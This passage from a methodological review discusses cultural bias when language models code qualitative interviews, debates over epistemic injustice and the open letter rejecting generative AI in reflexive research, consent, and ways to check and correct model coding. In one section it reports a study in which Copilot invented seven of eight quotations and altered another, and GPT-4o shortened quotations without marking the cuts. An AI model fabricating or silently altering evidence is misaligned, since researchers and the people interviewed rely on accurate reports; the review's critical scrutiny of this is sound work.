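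Two things weaken the evidence for cultural flattening. First, the human morals were written by different people, while the model's all came from a single model, and one person answering in 14 languages would also repeat herself. Second, culture made little difference to what the human readers wrote. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, morals written by two readers scored 0.42 if the readers had different languages and only 0.011 higher if they shared one. A model that ignored culture would therefore do only slightly worse on this task. Readers might differ more by culture when interpreting interviews about family duty or illness.

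In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to interview coding. They gave seven models the same codebook for 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. The models had to decide, for example, whether a ritual included dancing or caused psychological discomfort. The best average F1 score was only 0.41. Models did best on features the text stated openly and worst on those a reader had to infer.

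Scores were not highest for Europe and North America, although they should have been if distance from the West were the main problem. Texts from Oceania scored about 0.04 lower than others, and most models also did worse on texts from North America. Only Perplexity Sonar, which searched the web instead of reading the text, did significantly better on Europe than everywhere else. These differences are small compared with the models' general weakness, which is evidence against a large regional bias.

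However, region is a crude proxy for how well a culture is represented in a model's training text. Ethnographers in North America have mostly written about Indigenous peoples, who are not well represented there. Ethnographers also explain customs to outsiders, which an interviewee talking to a neighbour would not do. And the study had no coders from the cultures described, so it could not detect misreadings that the experts and the models shared.

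Other studies find gaps between languages or countries but do not establish the cause. *CULEMO* (2025) tested how well models predict emotions in different countries and found they did better for cultures with more training data. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), GPT-4o judged whether documents were relevant to territorial disputes. Its F1 score against human labels was 0.87 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.54 in Korean. The paper says either the model missed relevant Korean documents or the Korean annotators marked too many as relevant. A second group of Korean annotators could have helped settle which.

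### Whether newer models do better

The blind comparison suggests that GPT-4o, which many of the published studies used, is now a poor guide to how newer models perform. In the humanitarian benchmark, GPT-4.1, released in 2025, matched the experts' codes 69% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched them 85% of the time without extra reasoning and 91% with a little, but only 86% on its highest reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more from reasoning, rising from 71% to 86%.

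These results also matter for interpreting older studies. Goodall and colleagues used some fairly recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, but told them to return only a number. If allowed to reason first, the same models might have done better on the features that a reader has to infer.

However, a later release does not always perform better. On the Moroccan answers, Gemini 2.0 had a lower kappa than Gemini 1.5 on the first run (0.63 against 0.73), and the two were almost equal on the second.

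Better coding in English also doesn't show that models have improved as much on less familiar material. Almost all of GPT-5.4's remaining errors in the humanitarian benchmark were on figurative answers, which is a reason to doubt that they have.

Researchers are already using later models on the kind of interview that nobody has tested them on. For *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026), a study of volunteer-run aid in Sudan, a native Arabic speaker transcribed 14 interviews and checked an AI-assisted translation against the Arabic. The team coded the transcripts first, then had GPT-6 propose further codes and checked each one against the interviews. The paper does not report how many of GPT-6's codes the team kept. Teams working this way could produce some of the missing evidence with almost no extra work by recording which suggestions they rejected and why.

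## Whether a language model should interpret people's accounts at all

Some researchers would object to a language model coding the Zimbabwean interviews even if it never made a mistake, because they don't think a model should have any authority over what the mothers' words mean. *Equity Bias* (2026) similarly argues that better data and better models are not enough to deal with injustice in how AI treats people's knowledge. Researchers who defend the use of models reply that people still make the decisions, and that a ban would leave many accounts unread. Much of the dispute draws on the philosophical idea of epistemic injustice.

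### Epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "epistemic injustice" for a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* describes her two main forms. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to believe a speaker less than she deserves, as when a nurse dismisses a mother's account of her baby's illness because the mother is poor. In hermeneutical injustice, people are at an unfair disadvantage because society lacks the concepts needed to make sense of their experience. Fricker's *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (2006) traces hermeneutical injustice to unequal power, which affects whose experiences a society learns to understand.

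One of Fricker's examples is Carmita Wood, an American university employee whom a male professor sexually harassed before the term "sexual harassment" existed. Wood could not explain what was wrong, even to herself, until she and other activists worked out the concept. Fricker calls this kind of injustice purely structural because it does not require a prejudiced listener. A language model could therefore contribute to it without holding any beliefs about anyone.

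Unlike Wood, Shona speakers already have a word for their experience, *kufungisisa*. Several critics thought that Fricker's account left out communities like theirs, which have their own concepts that outsiders do not share. According to Goetze's *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice* (2018), Fricker replied that the shared stock of concepts contains only those that almost anyone can use and expect almost anyone else to understand. A concept can therefore be familiar throughout rural Zimbabwe and still be missing from the shared stock. Goetze argues that the basic harm is that an important experience is unintelligible at a crucial moment, either to the person herself or to someone she needs to understand it.

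### When a general term replaces a local one

The model's interpretation might matter most to the Zimbabwean mother when an official reads the report and decides whether the clinic needs a counsellor. She and the interviewer both understood her distress, but if the model coded *kufungisisa* as "worry", the official has no reason to pay for a counsellor.

This would be a hermeneutical injustice in Goetze's sense if the official lacked the concept because people like her have had little say in the vocabulary of international health. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists such exclusion as "hermeneutical marginalization".

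Many lost words do not meet this test. When GPT-4o turned Ugandan women's "digging" into "physical activity", it left out important information, but readers already knew what digging was, so this was a poor summary rather than a gap in shared concepts. Replacing "ableism" with "discrimination" is harder to classify, because the concept of ableism exists in English but not every reader knows it.

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) extends Fricker's account to language models and similar systems. It uses "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where a system lacks the concepts to interpret people's experiences. Kay and colleagues also argue that testimonial injustice by an algorithm depends on people giving the algorithm too much credit. The official would be doing this if he believed the model's summary over a Zimbabwean fieldworker who told him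 that "worry" was too weak.

Kay and colleagues think generative AI could also help supply missing concepts. A model that kept the word *kufungisisa* and explained it to English readers would remove the misunderstanding, so accuracy solves part of the problem.

It would not give the mothers any say in the analysis. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness* describes "epistemic objectification" as treating someone as a mere source of information rather than a person with her own perspective and reasons. A researcher could report every word correctly and still do this to the mothers, for example by deciding without them that the study is about clinic attendance when they think it should be about bus fares.

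How much the mothers' say in the report matters compared with its accuracy is debatable. An accurate report that brings a counsellor to the clinic might do them more good than one they helped to write that nobody read. But they may want a say for reasons unrelated to the result, such as not wanting strangers to describe their families for them.

### The open letter against generative AI

The best-known case for refusing to use models is an open letter, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*. The authors are Tanisha Jowsey, Virginia Braun, Victoria Clarke, Deborah Lupton and Michelle Fine, and 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries put their names to it. Jowsey and colleagues published it online on 31 December 2025. It concerns reflexive approaches, including the kind of thematic analysis that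 Braun and Clarke developed, and it makes three claims:

1. Generative AI predicts text statistically without understanding it, so it cannot make meaning.
2. Reflexive analysis needs a subjective human researcher who has a position in the world and examines it.
3. Generative AI harms the environment and the workers who help to build it, including workers in the Global South.

The signatories conclude that generative AI is inappropriate in every phase of reflexive analysis, including initial coding.

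The letter's claims about meaning and about human researchers apply wherever the speaker lives, so they would exclude a model from analysing interviews in Ohio as well as in Zimbabwe. The signatories would therefore object even to a model with no cultural bias.

Even if models cannot make meaning, it does not follow that researchers should avoid them in every phase. Reflexive researchers already use dictionaries, which cannot make meaning either. The argument also needs the premise that every phase involves interpretation a researcher must do herself. This is plausible for initial coding, because a researcher who first sees the mother-in-law's remark under the label "lack of autonomy" may never consider that the older woman was offering help. It is much less plausible for search tasks, such as finding every passage that mentions a bus.

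The argument is also weaker outside reflexive research. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, points out that the letter sometimes makes broader claims, such as that qualitative research in general should remain "a distinctly human practice". But an aid agency that sorts answers into nine kinds of need wants to count how many people lack water, not to analyse their accounts reflexively. If a model counts them correctly, it makes little difference to the agency whether the model understands what lacking water is like.

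### Whether a model has to understand

De Paoli asks whether a person and a model working together can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's, and thinks that whether models understand is the wrong question. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing similarly proposed replacing "Can machines think?" with a test of how a machine behaves in conversation.

He tried this on one of the datasets from Jowsey's earlier study of Microsoft's Copilot. It contains interviews and group discussions with 12 parents who have traits of borderline personality disorder and 21 practitioners who work with such parents, about what parenting with those traits is like. Jowsey's team had given Copilot all the transcripts at once and asked for a complete thematic analysis. Copilot produced themes only about the parents, and it invented seven of its eight quotations and altered the other.

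De Paoli instead gave GPT-4o one interview at a time and asked for codes and themes in separate steps. He got themes for both parents and practitioners, and all 21 quotations in a sample came from the transcripts. But the model had shortened four of them, and his printed example of such shortening leaves out words without marking the gap. The original researchers had found a theme about the impact of trauma on the parents in what both groups said. De Paoli's separate analyses of the two groups produced no matching theme, although trauma did appear as a theme when he analysed everyone together.

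His test shows that Copilot's failure came partly from how the researchers used it. It cannot refute the letter's claim about meaning, because the signatories object to how a model arrives at an analysis, whatever the result. Just as a perfectly forged signature does not commit anyone to a contract, a text identical to a reflexive analysis would not be one if no researcher had interpreted the data.

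But this settles only what to call the text, and doesn't show that the mothers would be worse off if someone acted on it. De Paoli accepts that the two philosophical positions can hardly be reconciled, and he doesn't think his system would have done better than the original researchers.

A different reply is that a model can make researchers more reflexive even if it understands nothing. *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026, in Times Higher Education) describes a study of 371 transcripts of American schoolchildren's discussions. The human analysts had dismissed a child's personal story, but the model counted it as evidence for an argument. The disagreement made the analysts reconsider what they meant by reasoning.

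A model could help a visiting economist in the same way by suggesting that the mother-in-law wanted to share a burden, but it could just as easily suggest "lack of autonomy" to a Zimbabwean analyst who had already understood the remark. Models tend towards common readings, so a model's disagreement is probably more useful to an outsider who has missed something obvious than to an insider whose unusual reading is correct.

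### Who is in charge of the analysis

Several replies accept much of the letter but reject a complete ban. Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the letter's concerns about meaning, bias and environmental harm. She proposes shifting the debate to who holds epistemic authority (the standing to decide what counts as knowledge) and distinguishing AI-led analysis from human-led analysis.

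*Beyond Binary Positions* (Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI, like other software for qualitative analysis, can legitimately support reflexive research under a researcher's close control. *Generative AI, Researcher Reflexivity, and the Epistemic Politics of Qualitative Inquiry* also treats AI as an assistant, but warns that it can become a "ghost collaborator" whose part in the interpretation is hard to identify.

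The comparison with older software is only partly valid, because a traditional program finds the passages that a researcher has labelled "elder advises waiting", whereas a model may propose the label. If she approves 500 such labels in an afternoon, the model has done most of the interpreting, even though she is formally in charge. In the software engineering study that used GPT-4, the researchers reviewed every code, which is closer to what Friese and colleagues have in mind.

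Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, doubt that researchers can control a tool whose workings companies keep secret. De Paoli replies that people trust many things they don't understand, such as aeroplanes. But an aeroplane crash is obvious to everyone, whereas a report in which a model misreads the Zimbabwean mother's account looks just like an accurate one, and the only people who would notice the mistake may never see the report.

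### Energy, labour and open models

The environmental and labour argument does not depend on any theory of meaning. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, quotes the signatories acknowledging that the argument is more ethical than methodological, though they consider ethics and methodology connected. If the argument is right, it also counts against automatic transcription and other uses of large AI systems, including in non-reflexive research.

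Goh, who opposes the ban, agrees that this point deserves serious attention. He writes that people who train and moderate AI systems in Kenya, the Philippines and elsewhere often work in brutal conditions for poverty wages. Other AI work is insecure. The Pulitzer Center describes a South African worker, Tasneem, who spends much of her day refreshing her screen and hoping for a task. For one project, workers had to post elephant emojis to show interest, and those who were too slow missed out. A study of poverty that uses a language model could therefore rely on insecure work in the kind of place it describes.

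In *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?*, Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer object to treating "generative AI" as one thing. Many models are open, and researchers can configure them and run them on their own computers. Ibrahim and colleagues see such models as a way to find alternative readings and cases that don't fit, while people still make the judgments.

A small local model would probably use less energy than a large commercial one, but its developers may have relied on the same kinds of labour. The small model may also perform much worse in languages such as Hausa and Yoruba, so a team that chose it to save energy could misrepresent more of its interviewees.

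### Colonial patterns of knowledge

Decolonial scholars see these models as part of a longer history in which colonial powers treated their own knowledge as universal. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) argues that AI continues this pattern. It draws on Paola Ricaurte, a scholar based in Mexico, who describes algorithms as imposing a dominant culture and sustaining a colonial order. The paper calls it "hermeneutic violence" when AI disqualifies people as knowers.

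*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) describes a related concept, "generative hermeneutical erasure", in which AI systems present their answers as if they came from no particular place. This lowers the standing of non-Western ways of making sense of experience and gradually erases them.

This might happen with *kufungisisa*. If models code it as anxiety in one report after another, donors would fund programmes for anxiety and nurses would begin asking about anxiety. Mothers would learn that saying "anxiety" gets them help and start using the word in interviews, and models would then code their answers correctly. Accuracy measured against human codes would therefore rise as the local concept disappeared.

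That sequence is hypothetical, and foreign questionnaires or psychiatrists could cause the same change without AI. To find out whether models contribute, researchers would have to track vocabulary in the same communities over several years and compare those where health programmes use models with those where they don't.

Researchers in the Global South draw different conclusions from such concerns. *Navigating the meta-crisis of generativity* (Dahal, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at universities in Nepal, Bangladesh and Malaysia, describes a school project that used ChatGPT to analyse interviews. Community members distrusted the tool as an extension of institutional authority. The paper also reports that ChatGPT's interview summaries lost cultural nuances in a project on migrant labour. It is an opinion piece and gives few details of either project, so these examples illustrate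 the problems but do not show how often they occur.

They want communities to help set limits on AI, for example by restricting it to the role of a scribe, but they do not recommend giving it up. They also suggest acknowledging tools such as GPT-4 as "non-human collaborators". This fits poorly with their concern about power, because a report could credit the software by name while the villagers who explained their lives to it remained anonymous.

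### What refusal would cost

Goh objects to a ban mainly because it affects who gets heard. According to the study of schoolchildren, analysing the transcripts by hand would have taken two research assistants most of an academic year. Goh argues that few teams can afford that, especially in the Global South, and that many people's accounts go unread as a result.

Goh runs AILYZE, a company that sells AI tools for qualitative research. His other main example is an analysis of 298 reports for United Nations agencies, so neither example involves a poorly funded team interviewing people in its own country. His point is still reasonable, because cost already limits how many interviews some teams translate.

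Interviews with ten university students, five from the Global North and five from the Global South, give some direct evidence of how dependence on AI differs between richer and poorer countries (*Generative artificial intelligence and epistemic (in)justice*, 2026). The southern students often used AI out of necessity, including to get at research behind paywalls, while the northern students found it convenient but could do without it. The southern students also worried about whether its answers were reliable and suited to their context.

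Ten students are too few to represent either group, and they were not using AI to analyse interviews. But their answers suggest why the access argument and the decolonial argument can both be right. A student who has no other way to reach the literature benefits most from the tool, and is also least able to stop using it if it misrepresents her society.

The savings may also be smaller than they look. Couto Teixeira and colleagues point out that researchers have to check both what a model found and what it missed. Looking for missed material can mean rereading the transcripts, which the team hoped to avoid, so teams save the most work when they check little. If poorer teams rely on unchecked output while richer ones pay people to read closely, the accounts of mothers in Zimbabwe will be read less carefully than those of mothers in Iowa. The gap would be wider where models handle the local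 language badly, an inequality that Kay and colleagues consider an injustice in itself.

Whether a model should interpret interviews depends heavily on what it would replace. If 400 interviews would otherwise go unanalysed, a model's summary with a carefully checked sample is probably better than nothing. But using a model instead of two Zimbabwean research assistants saves money by removing the people best able to interpret the interviews.

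### Consent and control over the data

A mother who agrees to talk to a researcher may not expect a foreign company's computers to process what she says. She also talks about her husband and mother-in-law, who have not consented. *Voices of Researchers*, a survey of 214 researchers who use qualitative methods, found that their concerns about AI included privacy, consent and the loss of interpretive depth.

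Reusing old interviews makes consent harder to establish. De Paoli obtained permission from the UK Data Archive, which holds the parenting interviews, before running them through GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud service. But the interviews took place in 2018–2019, before ChatGPT existed, so the parents could not have considered this use when they spoke. *Open with Care!* argues that researchers should not share qualitative data unconditionally now that AI allows reuse on a large scale.

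Dahal and colleagues recommend explaining the use of AI in plain language when asking for consent. The Zimbabwean mother would learn very little from "We may use AI to help with the analysis." She would need to know which company receives her words and in which country, how long it keeps them, whether it can train models on them, and whether she can change her mind later. She should also be able to refuse to have a model analyse her words and still take part. Otherwise, if she thinks the project might bring a better clinic, she may feel unable to say no.

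Running a model locally keeps the transcripts away from an AI company. De Paoli mentions a team that used Llama on its own machine for this reason. But the model is local to the researcher, whose computer may be in London. A Zimbabwean university could hold the transcripts instead, and representatives of the mothers could decide on later uses. That would give people in Zimbabwe control over the data, but not necessarily over the interpretation. A mother can allow a team to process her interview and still disagree with the team's conclusions.

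### A foreign researcher with an interpreter

Human researchers can also lack the authority to interpret. Suppose a researcher from London who speaks no Shona interviews the forty mothers through an interpreter, then writes the themes alone at home from the English transcripts. She is human, can make meaning and can examine her own position, so the open letter gives no reason to exclude her. Yet she may read "wait until he comes home" as a sign of control, just as a model might.

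*Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025) describes researchers' failure to take a community's concepts seriously as a form of epistemic injustice. If the objection to a language model is that it imposes an outsider's reading on people who cannot answer back, the same objection applies to researchers who do this.

The researcher does have some advantages over a model. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a listener can reduce hermeneutical injustice by staying alert to the possibility that a speaker is struggling because shared concepts are missing, talking with her for longer, looking for further evidence and, if necessary, reserving judgment. When the mother pauses before mentioning her mother-in-law, the researcher can ask what the older woman meant, which a model that receives a finished transcript cannot do. This advantage depends on who conducts the interviews. Claude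 asked the questions in Anthropic's interviews, while a researcher who joins a project after the fieldwork cannot ask any.

The researcher is also answerable for her reading of people's accounts. The interpreter can tell her that she has misunderstood, and Zimbabwean colleagues can criticise her by name. If she uses a model, she is answerable for its reading too, but she can defend that reading only if she has independent grounds for thinking it right, and a researcher who speaks no Shona will often have none.

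Readers can also allow for the researcher's position more easily than for a model's. She can tell them that she is British and that a health charity paid for the study, whereas a model's leanings come from training text that its developers seldom disclose. But stating her position doesn't correct her mistakes, and a reader in London may share her assumptions.

These advantages depend on what she does with them. The table compares four invented ways of running the study.

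| Who analyses the interviews | Uses a model | A Shona speaker checks the interpretation | Mothers can object before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| London researcher alone, from English transcripts | No | No | No |
| London researcher, with a model translating and coding | Yes | No | No |
| London researcher and interpreter together | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zimbabwean team, with a model suggesting codes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

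If authority is what matters, the Zimbabwean team using a model is better placed than the London researcher working without one. The letter's signatories would rank the two the other way round, at least for a reflexive study. They could reply that the Zimbabwean team would do better still without the model. That may be true, but the team has a strong claim to decide for itself how to study its own society.

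The London researcher is in the weakest position when a model replaces the interpreter. An interpreter who hears the mother speak may volunteer that *kufungisisa* means more than worry, even if her job is only to translate. Without the interpreter, nobody involved in the analysis knows enough to object to the model's reading. Researchers already tend to leave translators out of their write-ups, so readers might not notice that a model had replaced one.

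Consulting the community does not always settle who has authority either. If the team presents its draft at a village meeting, the mothers-in-law may attend and approve the interpretation that they were only trying to help. A young mother who felt she had no choice might keep quiet, even though the outsider's code, "lack of autonomy", would have been right in her case.

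## Ways to reduce the bias and the evidence for them

Researchers who use a model can change what they tell it, which model they choose, how they organise the analysis and how they correct the results. Each change can help with some of the four problems called "cultural bias", but none helps with all four. Most tests so far have used quizzes, surveys or writing tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about how models analyse interviews.

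### Explaining the local context

A prompt can give the model information it might otherwise lack or fail to use. For the Zimbabwean interviews, a researcher could use the prompt to explain what *kufungisisa* means and that a mother-in-law's advice to wait may be supportive or controlling, depending on the rest of the interview. This mainly counters the model's tendency to favour interpretations common in its training text, but it can also preserve some local meaning.

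In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) tested how specific the cultural information in a prompt needs to be. They gave 12 models some of the NormAd stories about acceptable behaviour. In one story, a guest eats with her left hand. One version of the prompt said only that this happened in India, a second added that people there value hygiene in dining, and a third stated the rule that people avoid eating with the left hand. The general-purpose models did better as the information became more specific, although the test had only 29 Indian stories. Hints had a similar effect in Chhikara and colleagues' study of Indian traditions.

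Following a stated rule can be enough for coding, even if the model doesn't understand the custom behind it. The bigger limitation is that researchers can explain only the customs they know about. A model may also apply an explanation too widely. If the prompt says that Zimbabwean mothers-in-law often help, the model might code a case of control as support, so the test passages should include examples of both.

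Clearer coding instructions help even when the culture is familiar. Tang and colleagues compared a model's codes with human codes for a few interviews with American teachers, then clarified the definitions and changed the examples in the prompt. On 60 other interviews, the model's codes matched the human codes 80% of the time with the revised prompt and 63% with the original, when both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. Revising a prompt in the same way against local coders' decisions would bring the model's codes closer to theirs, including any mistakes they make. Changing only a prompt's tone, as the cow-urine study did, gives the model no new information about the culture.

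### Asking the model to read as a member of the community

Another approach is to give the model a persona, such as a young mother in rural Zimbabwe. Researchers hope this will bring out knowledge the model has but doesn't use by default. The approach is tempting for teams without local knowledge because it doesn't require any.

Some survey research has found that naming a culture in the prompt can bring a model's answers closer to that population's. Eren and Cook (2026) build on this in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, where they found that using software to search for better wording often improved the match further. However, *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) cites other survey research that found only limited gains.

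The closest test on real interviews found almost no benefit from changing the model's persona. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) used two small Llama models to code interviews with 21 Black American men who had survived gun violence. Telling the model to be "an African American studies anthropologist" instead of "a Black anthropologist" changed the share of its codes that matched human ones by 0.4 percentage points. Adding that the survivors were Black men raised the share of human codes it captured by 1 percentage point.

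Giving the model short exchanges from the interviews instead of whole transcripts raised that share by 32 points on average. Part of the increase came from the model producing far more codes, up to about 16,000, which gave it more chances to match a human one. The two personas were also similar, so the study provides little evidence about whether using a persona is better than using none. Still, how a team divides its transcripts may matter more than which expert persona it assigns to the model.

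Personas can also make results worse. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 296 questions about the culture of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria. On multiple-choice questions, ten local personas raised one small Llama model's accuracy by 8 to 13 percentage points but lowered that of AfriqueQwen, a model trained for African languages, by about 5 or 6 points. Three models showed no significant change with any persona. The Llama model gained most when told to be a professor, which suggests that the prompt made it answer more carefully rather than more like an Igbo villager.

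Naming a country can also produce stereotypes. Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 Indians to write short texts, most of them with suggestions from a model. When Sarvam-M, an Indian model, suggested a favourite food or public figure, 92% of its first suggestions were not Indian. When the prompt said the user was Indian, all of its first suggestions were Indian, but the model still wrote phrases such as "spices that tell a story". A similar prompt could add local colour to an interview report without making it more accurate.

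Some prompts instead try to reduce errors that vary between groups by telling the model to be unbiased. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), such an instruction reduced the difference in bias scores between speakers of African-American and standard American English by 67% for Claude Haiku, but increased it from 1.19 to 1.47 points on a ten-point scale for Llama 3.2. Researchers therefore need to test the instruction on the model they plan to use.

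Assigning a model a persona does not give the people it imitates any authority over the analysis. When a model plays a Zimbabwean mother, the real mothers still have no say, and describing its output as a community perspective would hide their absence.

### Prompting in the local language

Writing the prompt in Shona might bring out knowledge that the model learned from Shona text. To test this in Igbo, Uzor and colleagues had a native-speaking linguist score the models' open-ended answers from 0 to 2 for cultural accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.24 when everything was in English and 0.78 when everything was in Igbo. It was the only model whose cultural accuracy improved. Six of the others showed no significant change when the researchers introduced Igbo, and one got worse.

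Even Gemini's better score was low, and only one person did the scoring. The models that didn't improve mostly lacked the cultural knowledge in English too, so changing the language could not help. Several also wrote worse in Igbo.

Prompting a model in another language may improve its score without drawing on local knowledge. Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, asked models whether people in the US, the Netherlands or China would recognise a statement as a stereotype. Non-English prompts generally helped. When the question was about the US, a Mistral model correctly rejected 42% of the statements that Americans would not recognise as stereotypes when prompted in Chinese, but only 21% when prompted in English. A Chinese prompt is unlikely to add knowledge of American stereotypes, so the language probably changed how readily the model said yes.

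The study also shows that naming a country can have little effect. With English prompts, GPT-5.2 correctly rejected only 13% of the statements that Americans do not recognise as stereotypes. The researchers had switched off its internal reasoning, which may have lowered the score. A model that made the same error when coding interviews would apply a code such as "stigma" far too often.

The language of a prompt can also lead the model to assume the wrong country. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) describes models adapting their answers to the country they most associate with a language, such as Mexico for Spanish. For interviews in Peru, a Spanish prompt might therefore replace an American default with a Mexican one. Researchers can at least run the same passages with English and Spanish prompts and have a local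 coder compare the results.

### Regional and locally tuned models

Using a model built for the region is meant to make interpretations common in American text less likely, and it can also improve basic competence in the language. But Agarwal and colleagues found that six models built for India did not match Indian values or customs better than six general models. On the Indian etiquette stories, Mistral 3.1 answered 61% correctly when the prompt named only the country. Sarvam-M, which Indian developers built from Mistral 3.1, answered 35% correctly, barely better than guessing among three options.

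The Igbo results from October 2026 are similar. AfriqueQwen's open-ended answers were about as culturally accurate as those of GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and all three models averaged about 0.1 or less out of 2. When the same questions were multiple-choice, GPT-4o mini chose the right answer 87% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. A regional model's high score on a cultural quiz is therefore weak evidence that it can interpret an interview.

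One explanation is that these models learn a language without much local content. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) reports that Arabic models have been criticised for relying on machine-translated training material. A model trained on American advice translated into Arabic may write good Arabic but still give American advice. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) says that training on broad norms and values often carries over poorly to specific tasks.

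Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) report in *AlignCultura* that culturally tuned models had 18% fewer cultural failures on their benchmark of written responses. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the Polish model Bielik-11B came closest of three models to the survey answers of people in China, Slovakia and the United States. Since none of these people lived in Poland, a match with the model's home country cannot explain the result.

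None of these studies had regional models code interviews, and *The Masked Advantage* (2026) notes that strong open models adapted to languages other than English are scarce. Many of the general models in these comparisons are also old. For now, testing models on a team's own transcripts is a better way to choose one than going by where the developer is based. A team with hundreds of interviews already coded by local experts can also train small models on those codes, which Ashwin and colleagues found worked better than prompting.

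### Codebooks and codes in participants' own words

Local researchers can write the codebook before the model processes any transcripts. In Zimbabwe, they could separate "elder advises waiting" from "husband forbids visit", so that neither the model nor a foreign analyst has to put both under "lack of autonomy". This helps to preserve local meaning and gives some authority to local researchers, but not necessarily to the mothers, since a university lecturer in Harare may know little about life in their villages.

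A good codebook does not ensure that a model keeps local expressions. In the Ugandan fistula study, GPT-4o dropped "digging" and "jerrycan" even when it used the codebook of a team that included coders based in Uganda. Researchers can ask for these words explicitly through in vivo coding, an established method that uses the participant's own expression as the code. The code for the Zimbabwean mother's distress would then be *kufungisisa*, with an explanation for English readers.

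In vivo codes are easy to check because a search of the transcript shows whether the person used the words. The codes have to come from the Shona transcript, since a search of the translation would find only "thinking too much". In vivo coding can scatter similar experiences across many codes if mothers use different words for the same distress. An analyst can group these codes under a broader theme and keep the original expressions beneath it, so that a reader can see what the theme combines.

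Direct evidence on whether models do in vivo coding well is lacking. The wording of the instruction also needs testing, because Zhu and colleagues found that their models often discussed slang when asked for "codes". They had better results when they asked for "themes", but that word might encourage the broad labels that in vivo coding is meant to avoid.

### Searches for exceptions and checks on quotations

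After drafting a theme, researchers can ask the model to search each interview for passages that contradict it. If the theme is that families decide about care together, the search might find a husband who forbade his wife to go to the clinic. This mainly helps with views that are rare in the dataset, which an ordinary summary tends to leave out. The search will miss an exception if the model misreads it as an example of the theme.

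Coding the direction of each claim makes some exceptions easier to find. Causal Map (2026), a company that makes software for qualitative analysis, describes a method that records which causes people link to which effects and attaches a quotation to every claim. An analyst can then look for contested links, for example where one person says a mother-in-law's advice delayed care and another says it did not. The company's description includes no measurement of how many exceptions the method finds.

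A person can quickly read the exceptions that a model finds, but the interviews in which it finds none also need checking. If a researcher reads 30 of these interviews, chosen at random, and finds no exceptions, up to about 10% of the rest could still contain one. A random sample of 30 would miss exceptions that common about 4% of the time.

A script should also check that each quotation appears in the transcript under the right speaker's number, and a person should read the sentences around it for misleading cuts. These checks protect local meaning in the quoted passages, which readers are most likely to remember, but not in the rest of the transcript.

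### Several models and several runs

Running several models can show where an interpretation is uncertain. In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, Jain, Suh and colleagues (2026) had three models each analyse one interview with a therapist six times. For each model, they kept the themes that appeared in at least half of its runs. They recommend that people review interpretations that only some models produce.

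Keeping only themes that recur across runs could strengthen the bias towards a dominant interpretation. In the earlier example, a model that chose readings in proportion to their probability would give the local reading of the mother-in-law's remark 25% of the time. Over six independent runs, that reading would have an 82% chance of appearing at least once, but only a 17% chance of appearing in three or more runs. A team looking for local meanings should therefore read the rare interpretations before applying any threshold. This won't help if the model gives the likelier reading every time, as GPT-4o did in Jang and colleagues' experiment.

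Another model is a poor judge of which interpretation is right. Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the other models' answers and compared its scores with the linguist's. The scores agreed closely on language quality (weighted kappa 0.83) but hardly at all on cultural accuracy (kappa below 0.12), where Gemini's scores were too high. Someone who knows the community should review the cases where models disagree, along with a random sample of those where they agree, since several models may share the same mistake.

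Models can help to revise their own and each other's drafts. Wan and colleagues had models criticise and rewrite interview scripts that treated Americans as insiders and people from other countries as outsiders. When Llama reviewed its own scripts, the difference between how it treated the US and other countries fell by about 90%. However, this difference would also shrink if the model started writing about Americans as an outsider, and adopting an insider's tone is much easier than interpreting what an insider means.

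### Correcting the numbers with a random sample

When a study counts codes, researchers can estimate the model's error and subtract it, even if nobody knows why the model is wrong. This addresses errors that differ between groups. Experts need to recode a random sample without seeing the model's answers.

Suppose a model codes 10,000 interviews with refugees and 10,000 with hosts, and applies the code "worry about school fees" to 28% of the host interviews. Local experts recode 200 randomly chosen host interviews and find that the model wrongly applied the code in 24 and missed it in eight. The model therefore overcounted by 16 in 200, or 8 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 28% − 8% = 20%.

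The standard error measures how much this estimate would vary from one random sample to another:

standard error = √[(0.12 + 0.04 − 0.08²) / 200] ≈ 0.028

The share of false positives is 0.12, the share of missed cases is 0.04, and the difference between them is 0.08. With a standard error of 2.8 points, the true rate is probably between about 15% and 25%.

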